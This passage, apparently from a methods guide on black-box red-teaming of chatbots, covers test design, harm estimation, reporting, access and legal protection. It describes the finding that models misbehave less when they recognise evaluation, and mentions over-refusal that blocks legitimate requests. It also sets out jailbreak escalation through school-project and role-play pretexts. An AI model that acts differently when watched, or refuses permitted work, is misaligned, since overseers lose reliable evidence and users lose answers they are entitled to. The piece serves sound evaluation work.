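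Changes made to a chatbot after a test limit what the test shows about its current behavior. Aciman told NPR that Anthropic had recently updated the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. Claude did produce the lists when tested, but the current version might not. A new model can also change how the app's answers differ from the API's. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared health answers from the API, ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health, and several differences reversed direction when the underlying GPT model changed.

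### What happens after the reply

Some safeguards act after the chatbot has answered. OpenAI also said in its 2025 statement on long conversations that when it detected a user planning to harm other people, it sent the conversation to trained human reviewers, who could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company could alert the police. At the time, it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing users' privacy.

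If the company bans a tester's account two days after a conversation, the tester has evidence of enforcement, but may not learn from the notice which message led to the ban. If the tester sees no response, the company may have missed the conversation, reviewed it and decided not to act, or limited the account without the tester noticing. The absence of a ban is therefore weak evidence that the company did not review the conversation.

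Parental alerts are easier to observe, because a tester can control both accounts. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) developed prompts through the API, sometimes with a homework or story pretext. People then entered them in ChatGPT from a child's account while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox. Prompts about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes led to an alert, but those about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware never did.

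ChatGPT gave almost no inappropriate answers in most of the categories without alerts. A missing alert is less serious after a refusal than after a harmful answer, though a parent might still want to know about an attempt to write malware. Ersoz and colleagues could not tell why alerts were missing. OpenAI might have excluded those categories on purpose, set the threshold for an alert too high, or sent an email that never arrived.

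Enforcement after an unsafe reply doesn't make the reply safe, but it can change the consequences. A parent alerted within minutes might help a child before any harm occurs. A ban might stop an attacker after 50 attempts, which would make the calculation with 1,200 tries too pessimistic, unless the attacker opens another account.

### From a broken rule to harm

In the voting study, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, but only 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, perhaps by making them miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. Even the smaller figure measures only possible harm, since nobody counted how many people lost a chance to vote because of a chatbot.

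To estimate the harm that a chatbot adds, a researcher would have to compare it with what people would otherwise use:

added harm = harm with the chatbot − harm with the alternative

Asking a chatbot may leave a voter worse off than checking an official website but better off than relying on a friend's memory. Metaxa and Engler cite an experiment in which people learned as much about political issues from language models as from Google Search. It measured knowledge, not harm, but it had the kind of comparison group that most red-teaming lacks.

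A chatbot that breaks a rule by repeating dangerous information from a widely available textbook may add very little to what a web search would provide. It could add more by finding a mistake in somebody's plan or adapting general information to their situation, even if every fact is public. A judge who checks only whether the subject is forbidden would count both replies as the same failure.

It is less clear that NPR's lists of candidates caused any harm. Aciman argued that the two lists from Claude responded to the criteria in the prompts. If the candidates held the positions the voter wanted, such a list resembles an ordinary voter guide. A company still has a good reason to forbid such lists, since even a slight bias could influence many people at once, but the journalists could not measure that influence from a few conversations.

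The results also could not show how often real voters receive such lists. OpenAI's spokesperson argued that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to any claim about frequency, but not to the finding that ChatGPT can produce such lists. The journalists' behaviour was not especially strange either, since plenty of voters are in a hurry and some will ask again after a refusal.

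Anthropic provided one of the numbers needed to estimate frequency. In a sample from one week in September 2026, requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. The number of failures among real users can then be written as

expected failures = N × a × f

where N is the number of conversations, a is the share that contain such a request, and f is the share of those requests that lead to a failure. For every million conversations, Anthropic's figure gives about 100 requests. If the chatbot produced a forbidden list in a tenth of them, there would be ten failures. Testers usually try to find conversations in which f is high, and their results give no information about a.

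A small share can still involve many people. Wang and colleagues note that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week. If one in 10,000 of them made a particular request, that would be 90,000 people. Anthropic's figure is also from September, and voters probably asked for more advice as the election approached.

### Could the chatbot recognise the test?

All these inferences assume that a chatbot responds to a tester much as it would to a real user who typed the same words, which may not be true. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, and a human baseline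 scored 92%.

There is evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that models secretly broke rules or withheld information less often when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. If this also happens in ordinary chat, red-teaming that finds no problems could make a chatbot look safer than it is.

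That study examined models carrying out tasks with hidden opportunities to misbehave, which are quite different from requests presented as part of a school project. The effect could also be the opposite, because a chatbot might treat an implausible story as harmless fiction and answer more freely than if a real person seemed to be at risk.

Some tests contain clues that the user isn't real. Ersoz and colleagues used a language model to write their child-like prompts and acknowledge that these may lack the spelling mistakes, repetition and changes of subject found in real children's messages. In one conversation that Kirgis and colleagues describe, the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at a hospital, while apparently continuing to chat with ChatGPT-5 throughout. ChatGPT-5 responded positively, but we can't tell from the replies alone whether it failed to detect how unlikely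 this was or detected it and played along.

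## How can a black-box test be made to show more?

When a chatbot refuses a polite request and a school-project pretext but complies during role-play, the change could be due to the new framing, the earlier messages or simply a third chance to answer. A tester without inside access can separate some of these explanations by running each step in its own conversation as well as in sequence.

### Four conditions

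Suppose a tester writes 50 tasks for the garden shop's chatbot, which may discuss only orders. Each task is a 300-word essay on a different tool or plant. The tester tries every task in four conditions:

- **Repeated request:** the plain request, up to three times in one chat, with no purpose or role
- **School project alone:** one message in a new chat
- **Role-play alone:** one message in a new chat
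- **Full escalation:** the plain request, then the school project, then role-play, all in one chat

With ten repeats, the test takes 50 × 4 × 10 = 2,000 conversations and at most 4,000 messages. In the two longer conditions, the tester stops at the first success. Both open with the plain request in a new chat, so they also provide 1,000 single plain requests without a fifth condition.

With made-up results, the main comparisons might look like this:

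| Comparison | Success rates | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request: first message only, then all three | 10% and 24% | The effect of asking again |
| First plain message and school project alone | 10% and 14% | The effect of the school framing |
| First plain message and role-play alone | 10% and 30% | The effect of the role-play framing |
| Repeated request and full escalation | 24% and 40% | The effect of changing the framing, with the same number of messages |

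Repeating the request without changing its framing lets a tester separate the effect of the framings from the effect of asking again. Success in the escalation rose 30 points, from 10% after the first message to 40% after the third. The repeated request gained 14 points, so the framings added only 16. A tester who ran only the escalation couldn't make this distinction and might attribute the whole gain to the framings. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend the same kind of check for any new jailbreak that gets several tries, which should clearly beat repeated sampling of the original request. They also suggest a stronger baseline, in which the tester makes a small random change to the request each time.

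The same conversations can show whether the chat history helped the escalation succeed. For each task, the tester groups one plain first message, one school-project chat and one role-play chat, and checks whether any of the three succeeded. If, for example, 45% of the groups contain a success but only 40% of the escalations succeed, the earlier refusals probably made the later framings less effective. If the escalations succeed more often than the groups, the history probably helped.

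The four conditions don't show whether the order of the framings matters. Role-play always comes last in the escalation, so its success may depend on the school-project pretext before it. A fifth condition with the two framings reversed would test this, but it would require 500 more conversations.

### Getting a fair comparison

Wording can easily distort the results, as the control prompts in the persuasion experiment showed, so a single school-project message would test its particular wording more than the framing. The tester could write ten versions of each message and use each version once per task. If the tester wants to adapt messages to the chatbot's replies, they must also be free to adapt the repeated request, as long as they don't add a purpose or role to it.

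The tester should settle on the tasks before seeing how the chatbot responds to them. If the tester keeps only the tasks that the chatbot refused in a trial run, some will be tasks it refused by chance. The chatbot will comply with several of those next time whatever the framing, which makes any second attempt look effective. Repeating each request also reduces the role of chance. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that a moderate number of samples was often enough to reveal most harmful behaviour, and that taking more added little.

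The tester should also run the four conditions in a random order over the same days, so that an update to the chatbot isn't mistaken for the effect of a framing. Random order also helps if the company suspends the account partway through, as OpenAI did with one of the accounts in the October 2026 retest of ChatGPT, because the missing conversations would come from all four conditions.

Since every task appears in every condition, the tester can subtract one rate from another task by task. This gives 50 differences between the full escalation and the repeated request. If s is their standard deviation, which describes how much they vary, the 95% margin of error on the average difference is about

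margin = 1.96 × s ÷ √50

If s is 30 percentage points, the margin is about 8 points. A 16-point effect would be well outside that margin, but the apparent 4-point effect of the school-project pretext might need a larger test to detect. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce the margin to about 6 points.

### Matched legitimate requests

A chatbot that refuses everything would get a perfect score in all four conditions. To catch this, the tester pairs each restricted task with a legitimate one that resembles it as closely as possible. The lawnmower essay could be paired with a question about when a lawnmower order will arrive, which the garden shop wants its chatbot to answer.

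*Membrane* (2026), a paper on defending AI agents, describes pairing harmful requests with similar harmless ones as the established way to measure over-refusal, which is refusing requests that a system should answer. One of its two test sets came with the harmless requests. For the other, a language model wrote them and people checked them. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), both requests in a pair concern the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. A model that reacts only to the topic would treat the two alike. The paper also uses alarming words in innocent settings, such as "shoot" in a discussion of competitive games.

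The test needs to use the same framings for legitimate requests as for restricted ones. A customer might say that the question about the lawnmower order is for a school project on deliveries, or ask the chatbot to answer as a retired gardener. If the chatbot then refuses a question it would normally answer, it may be reacting to the framing. A shop that blocked every message mentioning school would do well on the restricted tasks, but the legitimate tasks would show that it was also blocking questions it should answer.

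A simple summary is the share of legitimate requests answered minus the share of restricted requests answered, which statisticians call Youden's index:

| Chatbot | Legitimate requests answered | Restricted requests answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Answers everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Mostly follows the rule | 95% | 10% | 85 points |

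The tester should publish both shares as well as the difference, because the two kinds of mistake rarely matter equally. A garden shop may not mind if its chatbot occasionally writes an essay. A chatbot that gives medical information can do harm both by answering questions it should refuse and by refusing questions it should answer.

Ready-made prompt pairs may not suit a test of a deployed product. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) used paired prompts to study where refusal occurs inside a model. It kept only the harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the version without safety training answered. This makes sense for finding the effect of safety training, but it removes the harmful prompts that the safety-trained model answered, which are the failures a product tester needs to count.

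### What a published result should state

Even a carefully designed test is of limited use if readers can't tell how the tester carried it out. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of attack success rates were often ambiguous and that researchers often left the calculation out of the code they released. Readers usually can't fix these problems later without very detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own paper because existing logs lacked enough detail.

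| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Products with the same name or underlying model can have different safeguards |
| Dates | A company may have changed the chatbot before or during the test |
| Account type | Age, country and subscription can affect the reply |
| Settings | Memory, web search and randomness can change the result |
| Attempt budget | Extra tries raise the success rate, so readers need the limits and the rule for stopping |
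| Judge and error rates | Readers need to know what counted as a failure and how often the judge got it wrong |
| All transcripts, or a random sample | Chosen highlights can't show what a typical reply looked like |
| Company response | It may reveal a fault in the test or a repair that has made the result out of date |

Paid and free ChatGPT responded differently in Schoene and Canca's self-harm study, which shows why the version and the account type matter. They used GPT-4o on the free account until they reached its usage limit, then continued with ChatGPT's standard model. Some of the free version's refusals may therefore have come from a different model. Their Claude account was an enterprise version offered to universities, so the result might not apply to an ordinary subscriber.

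Testers should measure the judge's error rate separately for each of the four conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that an attack can change this rate, for instance by causing the target to produce confused text that the judge scores as compliance. A judge that counts a vivid but useless story as an essay would exaggerate the effect of role-play. A judge that searches for refusal phrases might miss a refusal given in character as a gardener. To estimate the error rates, a person could check 100 random replies from each condition without seeing the judge's verdicts.

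Saved replies also let other researchers apply a different standard. Nguyen and colleagues point out that judges can be compared fairly only if they score the same saved replies. Their own draft doesn't fully meet this requirement because it leaves out some details of how they selected replies. They acknowledge this and say that their main table does not compare attacks under equal conditions.

### What wider access would add

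The four conditions can show that role-play makes the garden shop's chatbot break its rule more often, but not which part of the system lets the essays through. With the shop's help, the tester could run the same 2,000 conversations with the output filter on and off to see how many essays it stops. The system prompt would show whether the rule has an exception for schools, and the logs would show which model wrote each reply.

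Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Someone with a model's weights can calculate which changes to a message are most likely to break the model, while an outside tester has to guess. The model's internal activity can provide evidence about why it gave an answer, and fine-tuning (training the model further) can reveal abilities that refusals normally hide. Auditors can also use documents and internal test results to find weaknesses that outsiders wouldn't think to look for.

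How much access to the weights would help depends on what the auditor wants to claim. If the chatbot has already written an essay it should have refused to write, that proves it can fail, and access would add nothing to the proof. Access matters much more if the auditor wants to claim that the chatbot is safe against determined attackers. It still wouldn't prove that claim, but it would let the auditor search for failures far more thoroughly.

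*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives several reasons for treating black-box access as the minimum for an audit. Such access lets auditors try new inputs on the actual system, which they couldn't do with only records of past behaviour. The same test works on very different models because it doesn't depend on how they work internally. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of giving auditors more access, such as a leak of the model. The paper leaves open when auditors need stronger access and how a standard procedure should vary with the access available.

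Outside tests are also independent, because a tester with an ordinary account doesn't need the company to approve the questions or the publication date. They don't take much labor either. At one minute per message, one person could send all 4,000 messages in the garden shop test in about 67 hours, although checking the replies would take longer.

People outside a company may also think of more realistic situations. *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* (Weedon, Skeadas and Amos, 2025) describes a workshop where regulators, academics, campaigners and safety staff tested chatbots as a virtual therapist and a history tutor. The models consistently refused openly harmful requests but had more trouble when something the user had said earlier made a normally harmless answer potentially dangerous. In one conversation, a participant falsely suggested that Sigmund Freud was afraid of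 spiders, and the history tutor repeated the claim in later replies.

When participants switched from English to Spanish, models that had kept to suitable boundaries began to offer unrequested advice about infidelity. The workshop produced no failure rates, so we can't tell how common these failures are. But it produced examples that a larger test could follow up, including some harms that Weedon and colleagues say did not match the risks companies usually try to reduce. They also worry that organisations may use red-teaming merely "to check a box".

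### Access by invitation

Testers need an invitation from the developer to get the most access. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have said they gave their models to government researchers, who found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. A 2026 US executive order also relies on developers to volunteer their models for government testing before release. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether this will work, because companies are unsure what they would gain and give up by taking part.

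Evaluators with pre-release access can query a model without its safeguards, which outsiders can't do, and learn what it could do if those safeguards failed. To learn how well the safeguards work, they would also need to test the model with them on. Neither result necessarily applies to the final product, because the company may change its filters or instructions before release.

OpenAI also runs a network of outside red-teamers. Johnson reports that the company selects the members, commissions the work and decides which researchers to use. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate programme for work on safety and misuse. These testers may see more than the public does, but the company has more influence over who tests its models and what they examine.

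Outsiders can have difficulty checking red-teaming results. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* criticizes developers for promoting the safety of their models on the basis of internal red-teaming without releasing evaluations that others can reproduce. An outside test with the four conditions and full transcripts would reveal far less about the model than internal red-teaming, but anyone with an account could repeat it.

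### Disclosure and replication

Publishing everything is risky when the requests are dangerous, so Schoene and Canca left out the prompts for their strongest attacks. They hoped to publish a complete version once the companies had fixed the problems. Other researchers can request the full transcripts if an ethics board approves.

This arrangement keeps the most effective wording away from casual readers, but it makes the study harder to check. The study had no fixed threshold for a failure, so readers have to rely on the researchers' judgement unless they can see the transcripts. Journalists and independent testers usually have no ethics board to approve a request. If the prompts are withheld until the chatbot is repaired, the version that failed may no longer exist by the time everybody can read them. A failed attempt to reproduce the result could then mean either that the repair worked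 or that the original finding was unreliable.

Testers can avoid part of this conflict by using harmless tasks that the chatbot isn't allowed to do. A tester could publish every message and reply from the garden shop test without helping anyone cause harm. But a framing that works on lawnmower essays may not work on dangerous requests. For example, the students in Rome got past an arbitrary restriction far more often than they succeeded overall. For dangerous subjects, a tester could publish the design, the counts and the judge's error rates, and let a few independent reviewers see a random sample of the transcripts.

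Company disclosure rules can also conflict with tests that measure how often an attack works. According to Johnson, Anthropic asks researchers in its policy to do only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. That makes sense for a software flaw, where one demonstration is usually enough. Read literally, the rule would allow the first successful role-play but not the other 1,999 conversations needed to measure its success rate. Anthropic also asks researchers to notify it before they tell anyone else, though it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

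### Legal protection

Researchers who test chatbots risk losing their accounts and possibly facing legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that developers commit not to take legal action against people who test their systems in good faith, and not to close their accounts. It argued that companies should not have sole discretion to decide who is acting in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did at the time. According to Stanford HAI, none of the seven leading developers the paper examined offered comprehensive protection. About 350 researchers signed an open letter asking for basic protections and fairer access, according to a talk by one of the proposal's supporters, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*.

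US law still has no general safe harbour for this work. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, told Johnson that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Testing whether a chatbot gives a teenager bad advice, for instance, may not count as security research.

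HackerOne introduced a voluntary framework in January 2026 to partly fill this gap. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. It doesn't protect anyone who tests a company that hasn't adopted it.

Copyright law is somewhat clearer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. AI researchers lost a bid for an exemption in 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Copyright Office, attributed the researchers' difficulties to the companies' control of their own platforms, not to Section 1201. Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had supported an exemption.

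The Copyright Office's reasoning helped red-teamers despite the refusal. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office concluded that using a jailbreak prompt, opening a new account after a ban, or getting around a message limit does not by itself violate Section 1201. These acts could still break a company's terms of service or another law.

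The U.S. Copyright Office is now considering exemptions for October 2027 to October 2030. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets a deadline of December 7, 2026 for the first comments on ten groups of proposals, and two more rounds will follow by March 22, 2027.

New state AI laws do not protect researchers either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten measures in seven states, four of which had become law, and found that none makes researchers liable or gives them a safe harbour. It focuses mainly on people who use AI models to test other systems. Developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks may refuse more requests from these people, even when they have permission to run the test.

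The British government has included changes to the Computer Misuse Act, the country's main hacking law, in its National Security Bill. In a statement to The Record, a campaign for reform called this "a genuine turning point" but said the test would be whether the bill gave good-faith researchers a workable legal defence. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record in May 2026 that the proposal was "much narrower" than the protection researchers had hoped for.
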